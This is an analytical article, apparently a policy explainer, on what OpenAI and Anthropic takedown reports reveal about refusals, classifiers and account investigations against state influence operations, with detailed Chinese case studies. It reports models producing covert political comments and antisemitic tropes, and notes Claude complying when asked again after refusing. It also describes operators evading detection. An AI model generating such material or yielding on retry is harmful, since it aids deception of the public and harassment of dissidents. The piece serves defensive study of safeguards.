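# What disclosed takedowns of state influence operations reveal about request-level model safeguards

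## Request-level and account-level safeguards, and how to read a takedown report

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. A state influence operation is one run by a government, its agencies, its state media or their contractors. Governments ran such operations long before the internet, through front organisations and planted newspaper stories. On social media, operators began using inauthentic accounts, which hide or fake the identity of the person running them. They now also use commercial language models to write posts, translate them and plan campaigns. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

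Both companies look for this kind of use, ban the accounts and publish takedown reports on what they removed and why. OpenAI has done so since 2024 and Anthropic since 2025. For people who build or regulate these systems, the reports offer evidence on how much a developer can achieve by having the model refuse bad requests, and how much depends on investigating the people who make them.

A request for ten short comments about rising electricity prices is harmless when it comes from a citizen preparing for a town meeting. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that asked for much the same thing. The users wrote in Chinese and wanted English comments in the voice of ordinary Americans. They connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a connection comes from, because OpenAI does not allow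 access from China. OpenAI judged that they were likely the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Accounts on X, most likely inauthentic, then posted the comments beside links to genuine news stories about data centres and the price of power. The comments were part of a covert operation because of who ordered them and which accounts posted them, and a reader could not learn either fact from the text alone.

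### What a single request gives away

A request-level safeguard judges one request or conversation by itself. The most familiar is refusal, in which the model declines all or part of what the user asks. Developers train models to refuse. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company does this using a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and feedback from human trainers. The aim is for the model to recognise a harmful request even when the user disguises it as role-play.

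Refusals can be partial. One of the groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to outline a system for watching "key persons" on social media. The model returned about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data and left out how to collect it.

Other checks run alongside the model, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them most fully. Classifiers scan conversations as they happen. Each is a version of Claude that the company has instructed or specially trained to spot one type of violation. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions to the text that Claude reads before the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether.

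All of these checks draw on the request, the conversation so far, any attached files and, in some products, memory from earlier sessions. The operators of the electricity campaign, for example, uploaded a work report that set out their aims and their methods for keeping fake accounts alive. Such a document makes the purpose plain in the conversation where it appears, but not in a new conversation that contains only a request for comments, unless memory carries it over. Operators who load a file of standing instructions into every session, as some did in Anthropic's later cases, expose their purpose to the model each time.

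When a request doesn't include its purpose, a check whose only input is the text must return the same verdict on identical requests, so it either serves both the citizen and the contractor or refuses both. This limit is more a matter of logic than of model quality. Real requests usually contain some further hint, such as a Chinese prompt that asks for an American voice. Such a hint changes the odds but isn't conclusive, because translators, novelists and advertising agencies make similar requests every day.

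Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people who ask for comments on power prices works for a covert operation, and that a classifier catches 90% of those operators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 111 honest users for every operator it caught. A developer that refused requests or banned accounts on that signal alone would mostly punish ordinary users, and Anthropic lists limiting action against benign content among the engineering constraints on its classifiers. The signal can still be useful if someone investigates before acting on it.

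### From a flag to a ban

Account-level monitoring examines one account or a group of accounts by combining many requests, sign-up and connection data, and outside evidence. It can end in a ban. The companies do not publish a full manual, but their policy pages and case reports show the usual steps.

Investigations begin with leads, some of which are generated automatically. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and the matching of files against known illegal material, as well as user reports. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for account-level concerns. It introduced this method to monitor hacking and the use of Claude to control computers, and notes that it can reveal behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. Investigators also compare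 an account's activity with typical usage, looking for sudden spikes, and check internal data against other researchers' published findings.

Other leads come from outside. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, contains nine cases of influence operations, not all of them linked to states. Two began with tips, one from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and its partner INPACT, the other from OpenAI. Anthropic credits "internal detections" for two more and its own investigations for the remaining five. An "internal investigation" might have started with a classifier, a refused request or an analyst's hunch, and the wording does not distinguish between them.

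Next, a human investigator reviews the account and can compare months of requests with details that no single prompt contains. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, describes a group of users who claimed to work for European and American consultancies and news outlets, but prompted in Chinese and were active mostly during business hours in mainland China. Working hours are weak evidence on their own, but combined with the language of the prompts and the content of the work, they help narrow down the likely operators.

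The investigator then looks for related accounts. A single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection, according to Anthropic. Each time, the operator's software requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Such a rigid template can link accounts that share no name or address. Shared infrastructure can also reveal connections. In another case, about 70 news websites that looked independent ran from a single software deployment, which led back to one Claude account and a French advertising agency.

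The evidence described so far comes from inside the company. To learn whether anybody used the output, investigators search the open web for it, sometimes for exact strings of text. They need to search there because Anthropic, as the model developer, can see a campaign being prepared on Claude, often before the first post, but can't follow the material on its own systems after it is published. A social media platform usually sees the campaign only after publication.

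A match can also correct a false impression of popularity. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI counted 220 comments that a likely Chinese operation had generated for a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, and most of this apparent public reaction had come from the operation itself.

An investigation can uncover parts of an operation that the model did not produce. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with generated social media posts and led investigators to a sham research institute whose website ChatGPT had not written.

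After that the company bans the accounts. It may also share indicators, such as web domains, account names and server addresses, that other companies can search for in their own systems. For example, OpenAI noticed operators returning to its platform and tipped off Anthropic, which led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation. Anthropic also builds new detections from the habits of each operation it finds, partly because it expects banned users to come back.

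Request-level checks and account-level monitoring therefore inform each other. A classifier that flags a conversation may steer the answer immediately, and a pattern of flags can prompt an investigation of the account. A refusal also leaves a record, which grows if the operator argues with the model. Findings from investigations also inform request-level safeguards. In some surveillance cases of 2026, Claude refused a request but complied when the user asked again, or complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic wrote that it was using those cases to develop new safeguards and train its models.

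Request-level and account-level safeguards apply only to use of the developer's own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, in which case the developer receives no record of its use and has no account to review.

### The parts of a takedown report

OpenAI's case studies have a fairly consistent structure. Each case in its June 2025 report and in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has four parts.

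"Actor" covers the judgement of who ran the operation, with a degree of confidence. "Likely originated in China" describes a location, and "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" describes one person's job. Neither is a finding that a ministry gave the order. "Behavior" covers what the operators did, on the model and elsewhere, including how they ran their fake accounts. "Completions", a technical word for a model's outputs, covers the content, and "Impact" covers how far it spread.

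In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the middle two parts of this plan with "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity", which usefully separates what the model wrote from what the operators copied or made by other means. Anthropic's case reports cover the same four elements in a different arrangement, with a summary and key findings followed by sections on how the operators used Claude and how the company responded.

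Across the scams and influence operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report, posts from the same batch of generated text drew audiences of very different sizes. OpenAI concluded that the more likely cause was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. If that is right, the quality of the generated text is a poor guide to how much an operation achieved, which is a reason to study actors and behaviour as well as content.

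### The Breakout Scale

Both companies assess impact with the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published in 2020. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo set out to give investigators a way to compare operations in real time, using evidence that others can observe and check. The scale tracks whether content moves between platforms, between communities and into the wider world, but not whether it changes anyone's mind.

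| Category | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| One | The content spreads in one community on one platform. |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform. |
| Three | It spreads on several platforms and reaches several communities. |
| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it. |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. |
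| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. |

An operation can have a tiny audience and still receive a rating that sounds serious. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a campaign in defence of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still placed it at the low end of Category Four, in line with the category's definition, because some of its articles had appeared on Argentine news sites.

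Raters also sometimes apply the categories inconsistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but it reported no evidence that the content reached anyone beyond those accounts. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms. An operation aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK, which had access to television, satellite radio and several social networks, received a Two because the material stayed within the group's own outlets and amplifier accounts. By that reasoning, the Bangladeshi case also looks like a Two. A one-category difference between cases therefore probably carries little information.

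The possibility of fake engagement also makes these ratings less certain. OpenAI rated the operation behind the TikTok video at the low end of Three, but said it would lower the rating if the likes and views proved fake.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the more basic objection that the scale suits campaigns that aim to go viral but fits badly when the operator wants to build relationships or settle into a community. In the MEK-aligned case, for example, the operators had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, those contacts did not know that an AI was helping to write the messages. Such a deception can seriously harm thirty people and still rank near the bottom of the scale. The scale is still the best common measure available,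 provided readers treat it as a measure of spread.

### What the reports leave out

The largest gap in takedown reports is the lack of totals. A case study may mention a refusal, but not how many similar requests the model refused or answered that month. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how often a safeguard works. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, noted that the September 2026 report has no broader figures on the scale of the misuse that Anthropic detects. Martin also credited Anthropic with deeper analysis than OpenAI offers, and with technical indicators that security teams can use.

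Anthropic publishes some totals on its transparency page, but they do not help much. For January to June 2026, it reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or roughly 3%. These numbers cover bans for any reason, including use from an unsupported country, and do not separate out influence operations. They also cannot be used to calculate a rate of wrongful bans, because many people never appeal and those with a good case are presumably more likely to.

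The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page concern child safety and government requests for data. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies tables, required by European law, that break down moderation by type of violation, but only for users in the European Union. OpenAI may disclose more, because the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the act's strictest tier in August 2026. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. It is not yet clear that the new duties will lead OpenAI to publish a count of influence operations.

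Takedown reports also often omit dates and what led to the accounts' discovery. OpenAI's June 2026 report didn't include when the company banned the two groups of accounts or what first drew attention to them. Readers therefore can't tell how long the operators worked before they were disrupted, or whether a refusal helped expose them.

Published cases are also selected twice. Companies can write only about operations they have found, and those will tend to be the careless ones, whose users name their employer or upload their work reports. Operators who kept their prompts bland and their accounts separate may still be at work. Companies then choose which of the cases they found to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. A feature that recurs in published cases may therefore be common among influence operations, common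 among careless ones, or interesting to the people who write the reports.

Much of the evidence also comes from the operators' own status reports to superiors and sales pitches to clients, which they had reasons to exaggerate. A Turkish company's dashboard for a Malaysian campaign showed engagement in the millions, but the figures came from the company's own tools and Anthropic could not verify them. One ChatGPT user in the June 2025 report claimed to work for China's propaganda department, and OpenAI found no independent evidence for or against it. On their own, such claims show only what an operator wanted somebody to believe. They become more credible when investigators find matching traces online, such as a hashtag that appears in the week the operator said it would.

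A company that publishes a takedown report has its own interests, since the report advertises its vigilance and sometimes concerns its business directly. OpenAI depends on data centres, and one of the two campaigns it exposed in June 2026 stirred up opposition to them. The other criticised US technology policy, and its accounts overlapped with a network that spread false claims about OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the finding echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reported that, according to independent researchers, evidence of coordinated Chinese interference in the debate was thin and the dispute over power costs was real.

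This is a reason to separate the findings from the framing. OpenAI reported little or no engagement with most of the posts and acknowledged that the public was already concerned about energy prices. Those details are more credible because they fit poorly with any suggestion that foreign agents drive the opposition. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in some surveillance cases is also more credible, because a company gains little by inventing its own failures.

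Harsh readings of takedown reports may also discourage companies from publishing them. David Agranovich, who founded the threat-disruption team at Meta and now works at Google, warned after the September report that coverage would focus on Claude's part in the abuse and leave out that the public knew of it only because Anthropic had investigated. Martin quotes the view that companies will stop disclosing abuse if they get no credit for it.

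Individual cases can still answer narrower questions, and three are worth asking of each. What did the model let the operators do that they could not have done without it? Which signals exposed them, and did those signals come from a single request, an account's history or a source outside the company? Did a refusal stop anything, or did the operation end, if it ended, because someone investigated the account?

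## The refused plan against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a conservative politician who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. At the end of the month, the same user asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI described the case in its February 2026 report and linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

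The user already had a draft when asking for help. Its six elements were:

- negative comments about Takaichi, which operators would post and amplify
- criticism of Takaichi's stance on immigration, including complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents
- online pressure over the cost of living, from fake accounts and from local internet users
- accusations of far-right leanings
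- anger about US tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China
- positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

The user wanted the model to design and refine this plan. It gave no advice, and the user stopped sending prompts for a while.

The later status report's five main topics broadly followed the draft but no longer included Inner Mongolia, the apparent reason for the campaign. The user also claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI could recognise the campaign because it had both the refused draft and the later report from the same account. Someone who saw only the second request would have learned that a campaign existed, but not that ChatGPT had declined to plan it.

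Some press coverage focused on the refusal. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is accurate about the Takaichi plan, but this user mostly asked ChatGPT for other things.

### ChatGPT as an editor

The user mainly had the model edit periodic reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert influence operations against targets in China and abroad. Many of the targets were dissidents and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, the CNN reporter Lyngaas compared this use of the model to keeping a diary.

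OpenAI writes that the user "used ChatGPT to edit" these reports, so the model evidently did at least some of the editing. OpenAI mentions the request to edit the Takaichi report but not the model's answer. If the model did edit that report, a request-level safeguard could have prevented it, because the text showed its purpose.

It is less clear how much harm the editing did, but it seems to have given the campaign only minor administrative help. Improving the prose in text meant for a superior adds little to a campaign that is already running, and none of the online content that investigators found appeared to come from OpenAI's models. Investigators also learned most of what they know about the operations from the editing requests, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company let the user continue for that reason.

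According to one of the reports, 300 operators in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms. Others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere, and OpenAI inferred from the reports that the operation had at least hundreds of staff across China. The user described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands of posts on more than 300 foreign platforms.

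The user also referred to more than 100 tactics, grouped under themes such as manipulating narratives, attacking critics' legitimacy and applying psychological pressure. Some involved no posting. In one case, plain-clothes officers reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures. In another, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, about the dissident's public statements. The user also quoted an official who admitted that operators had not completed a scheme to send forged US county court documents to a social media platform.

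According to the user, the teams also relied on AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, mostly using open-weight models that they ran locally. Teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images, according to one monthly report. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it is plausible. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that Chinese police were piloting DeepSeek to combine case data and write incident reports. Most such uses in policing were still at the pilot stage, which fits experimentation better than fully automated propaganda.

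One of these models may have taken over the planning that ChatGPT refused. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), which drew on a press briefing as well as the report, said the campaign likely used locally hosted Chinese models. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* also said the group had likely prepared the campaign with a different model. OpenAI's written report concludes only that the operation apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

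Some evidence suggests that the operators used another AI tool. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, posted five cartoons about Takaichi and listed four as AI-generated, and the cartoons did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. But the cartoons don't show that the operators used another model to finish the plan. They already had a six-part draft and may have completed it themselves, so the case is weaker evidence of displacement to another model than the coverage implied.

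### What investigators could match

OpenAI's investigators searched the open web for traces of what the user described. Several claims had a counterpart there.

| The user's claim | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| The campaign launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". | Small numbers of posts with the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right ties and US tariffs. |
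| Operators built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website with personal details of over 20 dissidents. | The same phrase in the logo of revealscum.com. |
| Fake Bluesky accounts posed as dissidents to pre-empt their use of the platform. | Five accounts resembling the critic Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches imitating two other critics. |
| Operators faked the death of the dissident Jie Lijian. | A 2023 Voice of America report on such rumours, and an X account named as a funeral committee that posted an obituary that August. |
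| Operators got Hui Bo's X account restricted and surrounded it with copies. | A restriction on the account on 29 November 2025, and several copies in search results. |

The hashtag is the best of these matches because it was rare and began to appear at about the time the user was writing about it. Someone with no connection to the campaign would have been unlikely to know about it. Many of the accounts that spread it were also new, with creation dates clustered around late October. The Bluesky accounts are good evidence too, because OpenAI found them through a manual search, and five accounts imitating one person, all created on the same day, are hard to explain as coincidence.

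The website and the death hoax are weaker evidence about the user, because anyone could have described them from public reports. OpenAI had exposed revealscum.com in May 2024, and Voice of America had covered the rumours about Jie in October 2023. The restriction in Hui Bo's case is real, but investigators could not confirm its cause.

Revealscum.com, however, connects the user's reports to Spamouflage, an older network of inauthentic pro-Beijing accounts that researchers first described publicly in 2019. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) tied the website to that network and reported that its operators had used OpenAI's models in 2023 to debug code for the site's visual theme. The attacks on dissidents published there did not come from those models. Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) had already linked Spamouflage to individuals associated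 with Chinese law enforcement, after finding its activity on more than 50 apps. The FBI attributed some of the network's social media activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security.

One X account provides a further connection, and this one doesn't depend on the user's word. In January 2025 it posted nine replies to Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", insulting him and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. (OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese ChatGPT users targeting Li again.) The account then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag. The user had described attacks on Li, Safeguard Defenders and Takaichi.

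These findings make it likely that the user had inside knowledge of real operations, and they support a link to Chinese law enforcement. They are much weaker evidence of the effort's size. OpenAI concludes from one person's account that Chinese law enforcement is carrying out a strategy with "at least hundreds of staff", but CyberScoop points out that there is evidence of only a single ChatGPT account. The evidence for the 300 operators, the local models and most of the offline intimidation is what the user wrote in reports that may have been meant to impress a superior. OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither prove nor disprove all of the claims, and that only the social media platforms have the evidence to check some of them.

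### How many people saw it

As far as anyone could measure, very few people saw the campaign's posts. A YouTube channel created on 27 October posted the same video about Takaichi three times under different titles, and by 28 November no version had more than four views. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no engagement. OpenAI did not give the campaign a Breakout Scale rating, but posts on several platforms with no sign of an outside audience would fit Category Two, where OpenAI placed Spamouflage in 2024.

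The user reported that, across its wider operations, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. An operator has little reason to invent such a poor result. But few social media posts of any kind get that many shares or comments, so the figure doesn't show how the typical post did. Some of the shares may also have come from the operation's own accounts.

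The view counts for the Takaichi campaign are probably incomplete. The user estimated that platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts within days. Investigators could examine only what was left. Their searches would probably also have missed any parts of the plan that left no public count, such as sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents or winning over an influencer in private.

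OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter that accompanied the report, argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure and that the case matters because it shows institutional capacity. The point about measurement is reasonable for harassment, which may be meant to frighten only one person. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. At the end of November, Li Ying and Hui Bo still had active accounts on X. The evidence for institutional capacity comes largely from the user's own claims, whereas investigators could inspect the pages that showed low reach.

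### Whether the refusal made a difference

ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, and the operators went ahead with the campaign without it. The campaign reached almost nobody, but its poor results can't be attributed to the refusal because there is no record of how many people it would have reached with ChatGPT's help.

Earlier experience suggests that the outcome might have been much the same with the model's help. In 2023 and 2024, Spamouflage's operators used OpenAI's models to generate articles accusing Japan of polluting the sea with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, and a series of English comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia. OpenAI reported at the time that none of the accounts or articles it identified gained much engagement from real people, and that in some cases the only visible views came from its own investigators.

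A later network also drew little engagement. *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, describes more than 330 inauthentic accounts active between December 2025 and February 2026. One cluster attacked Takaichi around Japan's election on 8 February, which she won by a landslide. Reuters reported that FDD's analysis put 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels in that cluster and found low engagement. One tweet had over 1,000 views but only two likes. FDD judged the network very likely Chinese because of its messages, its working hours and location data from X. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the analysis "groundless". No public evidence connects this network to the ChatGPT user, and FDD does not say whether its operators used a language model.

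The hashtag offers a small test of whether better Japanese would have helped the campaign. The first version was awkward, and a good language model could have corrected it. In November, accounts began posting a more idiomatic version with the same memes, and OpenAI concluded that the same operators had probably updated it. The YouTube channel put the new version on its video on 18 November, and ten days later that video still had no more than four views. This is weak evidence because it covers one obscure channel over ten days, but it suggests that the campaign's main problem was the lack of an audience. New accounts' lack of followers and the platforms' removal of other accounts would explain the low numbers even if the refusal had no effect.

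ChatGPT's help might have mattered more for the parts of the plan that didn't need a large audience, such as complaints to politicians' offices. A well-written complaint can have some effect if one staff member believes it. The refusal may have made those complaints worse or persuaded the operators not to send them. It may also have delayed the launch, since the earliest activity that OpenAI dates came on 27 October, more than a week after the request. But Takaichi took office around the same time, which would have been a natural moment to begin, and OpenAI doesn't say when the operators had planned to start.

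The refusal didn't end the user's access to ChatGPT either. The account was still in use about two weeks later, and OpenAI has not disclosed when it banned the user or what first drew its attention. Investigators were recording the view counts by 28 November, so they had begun work on the case no more than about six weeks after the refusal.

OpenAI may have first noticed the user through the refused request, one of the status reports, an outside tip or a search for people connected to revealscum.com. The user was still able to submit the Takaichi report at the end of October, so if the refusal prompted a review, either the review was slow or OpenAI chose to keep watching. Whatever the first lead was, investigators established the main findings by comparing requests made weeks apart, searching for a hashtag on other companies' platforms and recognising a website from a 2024 inquiry. The ban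 stopped the user from using ChatGPT as an editor, but OpenAI does not report any effect on the campaign, which had been running without ChatGPT from the start.

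## Chinese accounts that posed as Americans

ChatGPT wrote the posts in the two cases that OpenAI published in June 2026, unlike in the campaign against Takaichi. Both cases involved groups of accounts that likely originated in China. The first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced the comments that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), an OpenAI official said the company did not appear to have previously seen a China-linked operation use its models in the data centre debate.

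The users asked for more than social media posts. The table sorts their main requests by how ChatGPT responded and whether the text alone showed a breach.

| Request | ChatGPT's response | Did the text alone show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying | Refusal | Yes |
| A design for a system to monitor "key persons" online | Partial answer | Largely |
| Comments and comic strips about power prices | Full answer | No |
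| Comments and cartoons about tariffs and technology policy | Full answer | No |
| Code to automate logins on several platforms | Apparently a full answer | Probably not |
| Tidying lists of usernames and links | Full answer | No |
| Work reports on running accounts and avoiding detection | Apparently a full answer | Yes, where they discussed detection |
| Batches of comments that included antisemitic tropes | Full answer | Yes |

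The word "apparently" is there because, for those two rows, OpenAI describes what the users requested but doesn't separately confirm what they received. It does list both among the ways the operators used ChatGPT.

### The refusal and the partial answer

The data centre group asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, to use against the X account that Li's team runs. The law-enforcement user had also targeted Li. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. A request to insult a named person gives a model most of the information it needs to refuse, regardless of who sends it.

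OpenAI does not report whether the insults appeared online anyway. The same users tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi, but the report doesn't include ChatGPT's response to those attempts. The "Tech and Tariffs" users did obtain material that harassed Chinese dissidents. Without the prompts, readers can't tell whether these users asked for something milder or ChatGPT applied the same rule unevenly.

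In another "Tech and Tariffs" request, the user wanted a monitoring system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by specific people, keep logs, download videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave a general 500-word answer that didn't cover how to collect the posts. The answer probably helped the user little, because such advice is easy to find.

### Political text that anyone might request

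In one set of requests, the data centre group asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The users told ChatGPT to attribute the new demand to data centres and AI and to argue that households ultimately paid for it.

That argument had a factual basis. Several of the resulting posts linked to local coverage of an auction by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, the auction closed at the highest price allowed and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. When X later exposed some of the accounts, it did not call any of their claims false.

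The opinion was also common. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from August 2026, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area (cited in Axios, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026). A rule strict enough to stop the operators would therefore have stopped many citizens too, as in the earlier false-alarm arithmetic. It would also have made OpenAI's product refuse to criticise an industry that OpenAI depends on.

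The cartoons present the same difficulty. *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* (2026) describes one in which President Trump saws through the ladder he is standing on. In another, he swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall that reads "Global Future". American newspapers print harsher cartoons than these. The users asked for pictures that left out China and its leader, Xi Jinping, which hints at where they worked, but an ordinary person in China would also have good reason not to draw Xi.

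Other requests looked like office work. Marketing agencies also need code to manage accounts on several platforms, and they order short, colloquial comments in bulk. Extracting usernames from a list or adding links to a worksheet is harmless in itself, but here it helped the users expand their operation.

In a less clear-cut case, the data centre group asked for messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, to talk about failures of US policy. The group posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, a tactic OpenAI thought was new. One such message would read like fan mail, but several to the same person in different invented voices would be suspicious. A request-level safeguard's chances of spotting this therefore depended on how many messages the users requested in one conversation.

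### Text that was objectionable whoever requested it

The "Tech and Tariffs" users also generated large batches of Chinese comments and articles on other subjects. Some attacked the United States and Israel, and some promoted antisemitic tropes, such as the claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion".

A refusal or an output filter should have stopped this material. An antisemitic trope is objectionable whether it comes from a government contractor or a private citizen, so the model could have recognised it without any information about the account. The request for comments on power prices was different, because ChatGPT lacked the information that made it objectionable.

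OpenAI doesn't explain why neither did. It also doesn't say how many of these comments there were, or whether users asked for the trope or the model added it while answering a broader request. If users asked for it openly, the model needs better training to refuse such requests, but if the model added it, the output needs to be checked.

The work reports look like another missed opportunity for a request-level safeguard. They described how to build credible, lasting accounts and anticipate platform enforcement. One covered Facebook in detail and discussed keeping backup accounts and hiding coordination from the platform. When a model is asked to polish such a document, the text makes the purpose of the accounts clear. As in the Takaichi case, though, the editing itself probably did little for the operation.

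### How investigators recognised the operations

OpenAI published five main pieces of evidence that these were covert operations:

- Both groups wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments, some of them in American voices.
- Both groups connected through VPNs.
- The data centre group uploaded its own strategy document.
- One "Tech and Tariffs" user called the accounts it ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with criticism or trolling.
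- Likely inauthentic accounts on X posted text and images that both groups had generated.

The language and the VPNs are weak evidence by themselves, but the strategy document and the "water army" remark are close to confessions. The posts on X don't depend on what the users said about themselves, and they show that the output left ChatGPT and appeared under false identities.

Both near-confessions were in text that the users gave to ChatGPT, so a classifier could in principle have flagged those conversations without any connection data or outside evidence. But someone had to examine the accounts together to link those conversations to a separate request for a comic strip.

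### Who ran the accounts

OpenAI named neither the private company that likely employed the data centre group nor its provincial government clients, and it did not report that any client had ordered the posts about data centres. Because the company worked for provincial governments, "Data Center Bandwagon" was likely a state influence operation run through a contractor, but the evidence doesn't show that Beijing ordered it.

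The link to the state is weaker for "Tech and Tariffs". Its users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, and they asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners, police incidents and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI concluded that they were likely supporting activities aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution they belonged to. One X account in the network posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to connect the two operations conclusively.

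Some coverage dropped these limits. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, wrote of "China-backed operatives", which fits the contractor better than the unidentified second group. Renée DiResta, who analysed platform takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that connection and device data may convince a platform that a network operates from China without establishing who runs it or whether the government directs it.

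### Ninety posts in January

OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it found activity on only one platform and no sign of wider spread. It gave "Data Center Bandwagon" no category but reported no meaningful breakout beyond the operation's own posts on X and Facebook. Posting on two platforms could technically qualify the operation for Category Two, but that rating would not be evidence of a larger audience.

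An outside researcher later checked part of this finding. In August 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X's sample posts used the same illustrations as OpenAI's June report. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, then searched an archive of data from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", a hashtag OpenAI had also listed.

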